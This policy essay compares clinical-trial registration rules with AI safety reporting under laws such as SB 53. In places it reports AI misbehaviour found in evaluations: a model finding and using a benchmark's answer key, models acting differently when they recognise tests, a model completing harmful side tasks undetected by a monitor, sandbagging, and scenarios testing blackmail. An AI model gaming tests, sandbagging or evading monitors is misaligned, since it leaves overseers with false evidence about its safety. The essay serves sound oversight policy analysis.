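It also needs a due date, because a missing result is not a violation until the deadline passes. The thousands of European trials with no end date were listed but could not be included in the count. Finally, it needs a record that software can read, with the same facts in the same fields, or the team has to check every entry by hand. The American tracker's year without updates shows that a format change can make even a good record unreadable for software.

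### Trackers of AI companies

AI companies have outside trackers too. The Midas Project, the watchdog that accused OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, runs Watchtower, which records changes in the wording of leading AI companies' policy pages, including changes the companies have not announced. It gives no overall score. Watchtower is useful under California's SB 53 because a company's legal duties depend on what its own framework promises, so deleting a sentence can remove a duty. It resembles the trial registry's page of past versions, which shows when a sponsor has edited its primary outcome.

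The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. The December 2025 edition assessed eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and information sharing. The institute gathered evidence from public documents and a company questionnaire, and eight outside experts gave grades from A to F. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest grade, a C+. The experts can judge the quality of a test, which no trial tracker attempts. However, another panel might give different grades, and a company may score better for answering the questionnaire.

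The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from researchers at Stanford and other universities, leaves less to judgement. It asks 100 questions about what a developer discloses on topics such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use the model. The developer gets one point for each question it satisfies. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Because the 2025 edition included new questions and new companies, the fall does not prove that companies became more secretive. The trial trackers avoid this problem by applying a legal definition that stays largely the same from year to year.

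| Tracker | List of what should exist | Due date | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDAAA TrialsTracker | Covered trials, inferred from public fields | One year after primary completion | Standard fields on one registry |
| EU Trials Tracker | Nearly all drug trials on the register | One year after the trial ends | Standard fields, but many missing dates |
| Watchtower | The policy pages it follows | None | Text on company websites |
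| AI Safety Index | The institute's own indicators | None | Documents and answers that experts read |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | The researchers' 100 questions | None | Company disclosures that researchers score |

The three AI trackers would miss selective reporting of test results. Suppose a company called Northfield runs 12 dangerous-capability tests on a new model and publishes only the eight with reassuring results. Watchtower would record nothing, because no policy page had changed. The experts who grade the Safety Index would see eight tests and might praise how well Northfield described them. The Transparency Index would award the points for publishing risk evaluations. If Northfield instead listed all 12 tests and marked four as unreported, readers could calculate that it had published two thirds of its results, and it would probably look worse than if it had left the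 four out.

All three trackers rely on what companies publish or choose to disclose, so more careful grading would not solve this. The Safety Index could add a question about how many tests a company ran, but its graders could not check the answer. DeVito and colleagues could count 1,523 unreported trials because sponsors had to register those trials before anyone knew the results. Counting unreported AI tests would require a similar register.

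Even so, an outside group could already track part of what SB 53 requires. It would list every new frontier model from a large developer and treat the release date as the due date. There are so few companies that someone could check for the four required summaries by hand, so it would matter little that software cannot reliably find them in a long PDF. The group would have to guess some facts, such as a model's total training compute or whether an update was large enough to count, as the Oxford team does with confidential fields.

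When a company's framework names particular tests, the group could also point out any that are missing from the system card.

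## International standards and the role of journals

When Congress passed the 2007 law, the US registry that outside trackers rely on already listed tens of thousands of trials, largely because leading medical journals had stopped accepting papers on unregistered trials.

### No registration, no publication

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which includes the editors of *JAMA*, the *Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, announced that its 11 member journals would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it by the time they enrolled the first patient. The rule applied to trials that began recruiting on or after 1 July 2005 (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005, *Is This Clinical Trial Fully Registered?*). Researchers with a trial already under way had until 13 September to register it.

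Federal law had required companies to register some trials since 1997. But from May to July 2004, drug companies registered only 66 per cent of the trials they were obliged to, compared with 95 per cent for the NIH, according to *Number of Clinical Trial Registrations Increases*.

The journals' deadline had a much larger effect. Between May and October 2005, the number of trials on ClinicalTrials.gov rose 73 per cent, from 13,153 to 22,714. *Clinical Trial Registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007) put the total at over 40,000 in April 2007, five months before the US statute. The rule also reached beyond American law. *Issues in the registration of clinical trials* (Zarin, Ide and colleagues, 2007), which used a slightly lower count, found trials from about 140 countries.

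The scandals over Paxil and Vioxx had already made companies nervous, so the editors were not solely responsible for the increase in registrations. But Deborah Zarin, who ran the registry, said in *National registry has grown to near 30,000 studies* that the "avalanche" began only after the editors' announcement, and the timing of the increase supports her.

In May 2005 the editors also complained that some companies had entered "investigational drug" instead of the drug's name, and warned that they would treat uninformative entries as inadequate. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) found that the share of industry records with vague names fell from 10 per cent to 2 per cent over that period. But companies left the primary outcome blank in 24 per cent of the 2,670 studies they registered in those months.

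The rule worked because it required companies to register trials at the start. When Ashdown, the invented antidepressant company, starts five trials, it doesn't know which will succeed, so it has to register all five to be sure of publishing the successful ones. The failures therefore go on the public list too. If editors instead asked for registration when an article arrived, they would learn only about the successes.

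### What the editors left out

The journals require researchers to register a trial but not to post its results, according to ICMJE's *Clinical Trials Registration*. Because journals generally refuse work that has already appeared elsewhere, researchers might fear that posting results would prevent them from publishing an article. In 2007 the editors addressed this concern by promising not to treat a table, or a structured abstract of under 500 words, as prior publication if it appeared in the registry where the trial was registered. The current rule, in ICMJE's *Clinical Trials*, covers tables of participants, outcomes and adverse events. Editors may still object to a longer account.

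The journals are stricter than the law in one respect. ClinicalTrials.gov can keep the entry for a trial of an unapproved device hidden in what researchers call a lock box. The ICMJE does not accept hidden entries, so a researcher who wants to publish has to make the entry public.

Compliance with the ICMJE's registration policy is still incomplete after 20 years. Nelson, Tse and colleagues, in *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years*, sampled 434 articles on trial results from mid-2024 and found a registration number in 83 per cent of them. In a subset of 100 registered trials, researchers had registered 23 late, and about a fifth of the published primary outcomes did not match the registry. The articles came from 322 journals, many presumably less strict than the *Lancet*, but researchers who register a trial late can evidently still get it published.

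### The World Health Organization's part

The editors adopted a minimum set of 20 items that advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO) had agreed on. The items include the sponsor, the drug, the planned number of participants, and the primary outcome with the time of measurement. WHO could not make sponsors provide this information, but the editors could, by refusing to publish trials with missing items. The set now has 24 items, and the additions include the completion date and a place for summary results.

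WHO also runs a network of national and regional registries that meet its criteria and send their data to its single search portal. A researcher in Sydney can therefore register a trial with the Australian registry and meet the registration requirement of a journal in London.

From 2015, WHO and others extended these standards to results.

| Document | Main contents on reporting | Force |
|---|---|---|
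| WHO statement on disclosure of results (2015) | Key results on the registry within 12 months of completion; article submitted within 12 months and public within 24 | Not binding |
| Joint statement by research funders (2017) | Each signatory to adopt a policy on registration and timely results within a year | A promise, which binds researchers only through their grant terms |
| World Health Assembly resolution (2022) | Governments to strengthen trials, including registration and prompt reporting of good and bad results | Recommendation to member states |
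| WHO guidance on best practices for trials (2024) | Advice on running trials, including registration and publication | Not binding |
| Declaration of Helsinki, revised by the World Medical Association (2024) | Registration before recruitment; publication of negative and inconclusive results | Professional ethics, though some national laws refer to it |

The 2017 signatories included the Wellcome Trust, the Gates Foundation and the UK's Medical Research Council. A funder has more power than WHO because it can withhold the next grant, but many funders have been slow to use that power. In 2022 Till Bruckner and colleagues compared the written policies of 21 large European funders with 11 practices that WHO recommends, and found that the average funder had adopted about four. The sample was not limited to signatories. A written policy also does not show whether researchers follow it. The NIH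 has had a strict policy since 2017, but it received results on time for only about half of the trials its auditors checked.

### Who could refuse an AI developer

AI developers publish system cards on their own websites, so a journal's refusal to publish would have little effect on them. Enforcement would have to come from someone else who controls something developers need and is willing to withhold it.

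Insurers have money at stake, so they could ask about safety tests before offering cover. But they could exclude catastrophic losses from the policy instead of asking, and the richest developers may not need cover. Standards bodies can write a reporting form but, like WHO, cannot make anyone use it. Government testing institutes can lend a developer credibility. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has started a programme that tests models on data they have never seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. But as long as companies submit models voluntarily, an institute that sets demanding conditions risks losing access to the models.

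Large buyers are more promising. The US government buys AI tools for many agencies at once, and NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation during procurement. The GSA could borrow the journal editors' rule and refuse to buy any model released after a set date unless the developer had registered its safety tests before running them. The register would then include tests of models the developer later abandoned.

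The main objection to giving buyers the role that journals played is that buyers have less leverage. Thousands of researchers competed for space in a few leading journals, whereas thousands of buyers compete for the products of a few leading developers. An agency that turned away the best model would hurt itself. The 11 journals also announced their rule together, which large buyers would struggle to do because many of them are business rivals. And buyers mostly want to know whether a model is accurate and secure, not whether someone else could use it to make a weapon.

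These are good reasons to doubt that buyers could demand expensive tests, but they matter less for registration, which is cheap. In 2004, researchers and companies feared that registration would be burdensome and stifle competition, but thousands of them then registered.

Cloud providers could act even earlier, because many developers have to rent computing power before they have a model to sell. A provider may also be able to estimate whether a customer has passed California's computing threshold. Its logs could help settle whether Northfield, the invented AI developer, registered a test before or after seeing the score.

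But cloud providers have serious conflicts of interest. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Google sells models that compete with both. A provider that cut off a rival over paperwork would risk a competition lawsuit, and one that shared customers' logs might lose those customers. The rule would also miss companies that train models in their own data centres, as Google and Meta do. Cloud providers would therefore be more useful for confirming dates to an auditor than for enforcing the rule.

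### NIST's draft on benchmark tests

Buyers who wanted to set such a condition would need a common form to ask for. On 30 January 2026 NIST published a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on benchmarks that software runs and scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary and divides it into choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on 31 March. Researchers at Princeton University submitted a comment pointing NIST to their work on how reliably AI agents perform.

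NIST seems not to have finished the final version by July, because a guide from that month still linked to the January draft. The guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the European Union and nine countries, including the US, the UK, Japan and Kenya. It advises outside evaluators to define what they are measuring before they test, and to record every change to their prompts, along with the reason for it and its effect.

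That is close to preregistration, but the guide leaves out human uplift studies, tests of safeguards, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results, all of which a safety report needs. It would not cover Northfield's 80-person biology study or the hacking test during which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

### One report for several laws

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a different NIST draft from July 2026, is the closest equivalent to WHO's list of items. It sets out a template for describing any AI model. NIST plans to send the final text to the American committee that takes part in ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations.

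The basic template has eight main fields, and only the one that identifies the model is compulsory. The draft also includes a more detailed version, the default profile, which recommends but does not require evaluation results. A developer could therefore publish a card with no test results and still follow the standard.

This is less of a flaw than it seems, because anyone may write a profile for a particular place or type of model that adds fields or makes optional ones compulsory, though it cannot loosen the basic template. California, New York, Illinois and the EU's AI Office could therefore agree on one profile for frontier models, even though their laws differ. The table shows what that profile would have to change.

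| Content a shared report would need | NIST's default profile | Change for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and release date | Recommended if outsiders can use the model | Compulsory, with a note of what changed since the last report |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk and their results | Results recommended; risk analysis recommended only after publicly documented harm from this or a similar model | Compulsory, with one entry per test and its threshold, date and uncertainty |
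| Part played by outside evaluators | Optional | Compulsory, including their access and right to publish |
| Steps taken under the developer's safety framework | Optional | Compulsory, with a reason for each test the framework names but the company skipped |
| Safeguards such as filters | Outside the draft's scope | New fields, including whether safeguards were on during each test |
| Redactions | No separate field | New field giving the type of information and the reason |
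| Format | Free text or structured data | Structured data for every number |

Safeguards would be the hardest to add. NIST found too little established practice for documenting whole systems, so it limited its draft to the model itself, leaving out safeguards such as a chatbot's filters.

The profile would also have to define its fields exactly. An "uncertainty" field is of limited use if each company calculates uncertainty differently. NIST AI 800-3 tested another statistical method on results from 22 leading models and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. Readers also have few other ways to check a score. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairings had a result from only one organisation.

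A single form with each field marked public or confidential could serve both the EU's AI Office, which gets a full report, and readers of the American summaries. The public copy would leave the confidential fields blank rather than remove them, so anyone could see which ones the company had withheld.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warns in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. NIST is moving towards tailored tests. Its August draft, described in ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), helps organisations design their own assessments instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests". WHO's list shows that a common form can accommodate such variety. Cancer and asthma trials use very different methods, yet both fit the list, which has grown by only four items in about twenty years.

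Even with a common form, companies may have to file more than once. A company that runs one drug trial in both the US and the EU has to post results in two databases, because each law requires its own. For AI developers to file only once, each state and the AI Office would have to agree to accept the same report.

ISO usually takes about three years to produce a standard, and its members may reject or rewrite NIST's proposal. California could move sooner by building a profile into the baseline safety standards that its agencies proposed in November 2026. If New York and the AI Office then wrote different profiles, developers would again have to prepare several reports.

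## Testing the comparison premise by premise

If California, New York and the EU agreed on a single report for AI developers, they could still be copying the wrong model. Tests of AI may differ from clinical trials in ways that matter. The argument for following the precedent depends on seven premises:

1. Publishing a study's full results does little harm.
2. A result describes a stable property of the product.
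3. Drug sponsors and AI developers are biased in the same direction.
4. The subject does not react to the test as a test.
5. A regulator already holds the full data.
6. The public can wait a year for the results.
7. There are many companies to keep track of.

If all seven premises held for AI, legislators could copy the trial rules almost word for word. All seven are roughly true of trials of approved drugs, but none is quite true of AI. A false premise could make the precedent inapplicable, change the design of the law, or make no difference.

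### 1. Full reporting does little harm

When Ashdown, the hypothetical antidepressant company, posts its trial results, a competitor may learn something useful, but nobody can use the results to hurt people. The full record of testing an AI model for biological weapons risks is more dangerous. McCaslin and colleagues give examples of what a developer should withhold, including detailed help with acquiring a weapon or with a critical step in an attack.

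Published questions can leak into training data, and a model can also look up the answers during a test. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a public set of hard web-research questions. The model inferred from the style of the questions that it was taking a benchmark, guessed which one, found the answer key and used it. Anthropic later marked three more answers as wrong and corrected the model's system card, lowering the best single-agent score from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent.

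Three leaked answers would barely change the score on a large test, but they would add six percentage points on a danger test with 50 questions. That error would at least be on the cautious side, since leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is. But a developer could also train its model to refuse the published questions, and then the test would understate the danger.

The best reply is STREAM's combination of redaction and attestation. McCaslin and colleagues redact the pathogen and the trait under study from their sample question but keep the four things an answer must cover, so a biologist could still judge how hard the question is.

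METR has already done similar work for Anthropic. METR (2025) compared redacted and unredacted drafts of a report on sabotage risk and found the redactions justified on balance. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, its staff saw five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a later report and got answers to more than two dozen questions. An attestation can be one sentence long. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of four developers, METR wrote that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, it knew of "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

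An attestation covers only what the developer shows, so METR could not attest to a test it did not know about. Anyone who holds a developer's secrets also becomes a target for attackers. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

The danger of full reporting therefore affects how the law should be designed. SB 53 allows redactions but leaves the company to justify them. Review by an outside reader would make those justifications easier to trust.

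### 2. A result describes a stable property of the product

A tablet sold today contains the same drug as the one tested in a trial ten years ago, but an AI model's score depends on the prompts, tools and model version that the testers used, and the developer may change the model a week later.

McCaslin and colleagues describe an invented model that scores 47.3 per cent on a test under standard conditions, but 63.7 per cent when testers give it extra supporting software, let it write longer answers and keep the best of five attempts. In another of their examples, a score below 60 per cent is strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability being tested. With that cut-off, a company could clear the first model or order more tests, depending on how hard the testers had tried.

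The numbers in this example are made up, but the effect is real. McCaslin and colleagues cite 2023 research finding that a single technique, such as teaching a model to use tools, could raise benchmark scores as much as making the model significantly larger. Even the effect of safeguards is hard to predict. OpenAI's o1 did better on two weapons tests with its safeguards on than with them off, although one would expect safeguards to lower its scores.

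Studies of people using AI have similar problems. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* warns that a model may change during a study and that people in the comparison group may use AI without permission. In a drug trial, the equivalent would be a company altering its tablets halfway through while some of the placebo group bought the drug at a pharmacy. The guidelines advise researchers to keep the model version fixed and to treat each study as evidence about one configuration.

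Drug trials also test only particular doses in particular kinds of patients, which supports the precedent. Paroxetine had FDA approval for adults but failed in trials with adolescents. The registry requires sponsors to describe who took part and what each arm received, and readers generally do not take an entry as a judgment of the drug in all circumstances.

A high score is also more reliable evidence of what a model can do than a low score. A model that has solved a hard laboratory problem once without help can solve it, even if it failed in other runs. A low score may rise later with a better prompt.

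This instability makes STREAM's fields for versions and elicitation essential. It also means that an entry with a low score should stay open, so that a developer that later gets a higher score from the same model has to add it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a new release or a serious incident should trigger a fresh audit review, and a summary could have the same triggers.

### 3. Drug sponsors and AI developers are biased in the same direction

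A drug company hopes its trial will find an effect, while an AI developer testing for danger hopes to find none, so they have different incentives to test carefully. If Ashdown recruits too few patients or measures depression badly, it will probably miss a real benefit and lose money, which gives it a financial reason to run a good trial. If Northfield, the invented AI developer, writes a poor prompt or stops testing early, it will probably miss a real danger and can release its model sooner.

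American trial law can leave study design to sponsors partly because of this self-interest. California's law leaves test design to developers who lack it. Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that a company that alters its framework has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The company can therefore lower its own standards if it explains why. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*, lists testing disclosure requirements among the provisions legislators dropped between the vetoed SB 1047 and SB 53.

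There is little proof that developers deliberately run weak tests. McCaslin and colleagues describe reports that gave results only for models with safeguards applied, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. They also cite companies that gamed ordinary benchmarks, but present gaming of safety tests as a future concern.

Some developers work hard to find results that reflect badly on their models. For the Claude Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic tested whether the model could carry out a harmful task on a computer, alongside its assigned work, without alerting a monitor. The company ran an automated search for the prompts that made the model best at this, a step that a company wanting a low number would have skipped, and reported the highest score. The model succeeded undetected in about 22 per cent of attempts, more than any model Anthropic had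 released before.

The closest clinical parallel to a danger test is side-effect reporting, where the sponsor also hopes to find nothing. The history is discouraging. McCaslin and colleagues note that for decades the tobacco industry used badly designed research to claim that smoking was safe. Articles on the Danish trials from the 1990s also reported harms in less detail than benefits.

But side effects are also where required fields have helped most. In the comparison by Riveros's team, entries in the US registry listed serious adverse events for each group far more often than the matching articles did. Sponsors have a reason to keep quiet about side effects, so this evidence is more relevant to AI than evidence about how they report a drug's benefits.

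When no patient in a trial has a particular side effect, medical statisticians also have a quick way to estimate the upper limit of the risk, which is to divide three by the number of patients. If 300 patients take a drug and none has a seizure, the true risk could still be about 1 in 100, because at that rate a group of 300 would have no seizures about 5 per cent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). The same applies to 300 independent test runs in which a model never gives a dangerous answer. An AI summary should give the number of runs beside the zero, so that readers don't conclude that the model will never give one.

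Because the incentives differ, a law that only required honest reporting could produce honest accounts of weak tests. It would also need a minimum standard for the testing itself, such as a required set of tests or outside testers who choose their own prompts. The FDA sets such a standard for drugs when it decides whether a company's trials are good enough for approval.

### 4. The subject does not react to the test as a test

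A patient's liver processes a drug in the same way whether or not anyone is running a trial. Many patients do feel better because a doctor is paying attention to them, but this also happens to patients on placebo, so comparing the two groups removes that effect.

AI models can pick up on the signs of a test and behave differently, and no placebo can cancel out that reaction. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a better comparison, since their software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but there is no sign that AI developers do.

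To check whether a model recognizes a test, researchers read its written reasoning for remarks about the test or use a tool that translates its internal activity into sentences. The first four rows of the table come from Vishwarupe and colleagues, who compiled Anthropic's figures. The last two come from *SayDo* (2026), which tested models on hazardous tasks, some in chat and some in control of a simulated robot.

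| Setting | Evidence of recognition | Share |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a public coding test | Internal activity | About 26% of problems |
| A test of destructive coding | Internal activity | 16% |
| Real conversations with users who had opted in | Internal activity | Under 1% |
| One alignment test of Claude Opus 4.7 | Written remarks | About 9% of transcripts |
| Hazardous tasks answered in a single reply | Written reasoning | 19% of episodes |
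| Hazardous tasks with continuous robot control | Written reasoning | 6% of episodes |

The low figure for real conversations suggests that the tool does not flag everything as a test. The two *SayDo* rates come mostly from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and cover only episodes in which the model's reasoning was visible.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. In one of Anthropic's tests, an early version of Mythos 5.1 spent many simulated months talking to a user who had become dependent on it, and it behaved well, encouraging the user to rely on friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test, but a tool that describes the model's internal state in words produced the phrase "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated". Anthropic acknowledged in its earlier system card for Claude Mythos 5 that rates of such awareness were significant and "not always verbalized".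 A report that counts only a model's written remarks about being tested will therefore probably understate how often it recognises tests.

Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. A model took more covert actions when OpenAI and Apollo Research suppressed its reasoning about being in a test, and fewer when they inserted such reasoning. In *SayDo*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. That gap could arise because some tasks are both safer and more obviously artificial. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated test and that refusing might be the right answer, but it poured the liquid because it decided the testers probably wanted it to.

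*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study that found that adding or removing remarks about a test had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The effect may depend on what researchers measure. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring test awareness in open models and found that the results barely correlated. A single figure for awareness could therefore mislead.

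Vishwarupe and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how much it could matter if a model recognises that it is being tested. A company finds that its model schemes in 5 per cent of tests, below a limit of 10 per cent. If testing suppresses the behaviour by 20 percentage points, the rate in real use is 25 per cent, far over the limit.

For a gap that large, the model would have to recognise four in five tests as tests and behave perfectly in all of them. If it recognised only 26 per cent, a measured rate of 5 per cent would imply a true rate of at most 6.8 per cent (5 ÷ 0.74), still under the limit. This calculation assumes that researchers detect every case of recognition and that the model is no more likely to recognise the most tempting scenarios than the rest. Even so, it shows why a reporting form should include the recognition rate.

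Developers may prefer to leave out results they no longer trust. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, quotes the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic said it would not report full results for three scenarios designed to tempt a model into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone. It left them out because the model had often remarked that it was in a test. Anthropic had a good reason and disclosed the omission, but a trial sponsor with an unreliable outcome would still have to post the figures and could explain the problem beside them. Developers should have to do the same, because a poor score is particularly alarming when the model recognises the test.

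Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters less for tests of ability, because a model that solves a difficult virology problem has the skill either way. But a model might deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic had another AI model rate 800 transcripts of Mythos 5.1's dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging, and none scored above 1 out of 10. That is reassuring, though Anthropic called the check lightweight, and it could have missed sandbagging that left no trace in the text.

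At the rates reported so far, models' recognition of tests changes what developers should report. They should say how often it happened, how they looked for it, and how the model behaved when it did and did not recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* also recommends rewriting tests to look like ordinary use. If models came to recognise nearly every test, the precedent would not hold for claims about how often a model misbehaves, because a complete and honest report could still give the wrong answer.

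### 5. A regulator already holds the full data

The FDA sees data on individual patients before it approves a drug, so the public registry is not the only safeguard. No American agency holds comparable data on AI tests.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues count on government bodies to check companies' claims under SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group has the better case on public summaries, because the state can demand honesty but does not routinely receive the test results that would reveal a false statement.

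However, even in medicine, the FDA's access to trial data has never been enough, as the paroxetine trials showed. If Ashdown abandons its drug, the FDA will never receive an application to review. The lack of an AI regulator therefore strengthens the case for publication, although it also gives readers less reason to trust what a company publishes. If Northfield reported a false average, perhaps only its own staff could notice.

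Outside evaluators fill part of this gap, but only when developers invite them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which drew on an unredacted version, concluded that Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly but that more analysis would have helped in places. Anthropic could refuse such a review next time. Anthropic itself also ran most of the evaluations in the Mythos 5.1 card.

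Because of this difference, developers should have to deposit their full reports with a public body, as those that sign the EU's code do with the AI Office. Companies may worry about leaks, but Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share secrets with financial auditors and potential buyers under strict terms. A few reviewers could read the most sensitive documents at the company's offices without taking copies.

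### 6. The public can wait a year

US law can give trial sponsors a year to report results because the FDA sees the evidence before a new drug goes on sale and doctors may prescribe the drug for decades. An AI product's life can be shorter than a year. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 is dated 30 June 2026, and its card for Claude Opus 5 followed on 24 July. The table also lists later releases and the outside reviews on METR's website.

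| Date in 2026 | Publication |
|---|---|
| 30 June | Card for Claude Sonnet 5 |
| 24 July | Card for Claude Opus 5 |
| August | Anthropic's Risk Report |
| 1 September | Card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
| 22 September | METR's summary of its pre-release tests of Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 20 October | METR's review of the Risk Report's section on misalignment |
| 5 November | METR's review of its section on automated AI research |

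Opus 5.5 came out 60 days after Opus 5. Under the clinical trial deadline, the results for Opus 5 would not have been due until 2027.

This premise fails, but that does not affect the case for reporting. The state AI laws already require publication by the day of release, so nobody is proposing to copy the one-year deadline. But a release-day deadline leaves outsiders no time to check the report before the model is released. METR's reviews of the August report appeared at least seven weeks after it, and Anthropic had released two more models by then. METR was quicker with an earlier review, publishing its opinion of the 11 February version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report on 12 March (METR, 2026).

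McCaslin and colleagues note that many company teams also run and review tests under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. A law could therefore require the developer to publish its summary on release day and a corrected version some weeks later, with any comments from outside reviewers. Reviewers can also keep pace if the developer lets them start early, as METR did with Opus 5.5.

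### 7. There are many companies to keep track of

Thousands of organisations run clinical trials, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. METR's pilot study covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in one month.

With so few companies, reviewers can also examine each one much more closely than the US National Library of Medicine could examine every trial sponsor. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Later that year, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses.

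Each AI company publishes a great deal, though. The Mythos 5.1 card is more than 200 pages long, and one audit in it included about 4,100 simulated investigations of each model. Having few developers also makes bias harder to prove. Turner's team could compare 74 antidepressant trials, but an unusual result from one AI developer may have no counterpart elsewhere. A reviewer who deals with the same company for years may also become too sympathetic to it.

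This difference favours AI because it makes developers' reports easier to check without affecting whether they should report. Standard fields would still save reviewers time, but a state office could probably start with a few specialists, each assigned to one or two developers.
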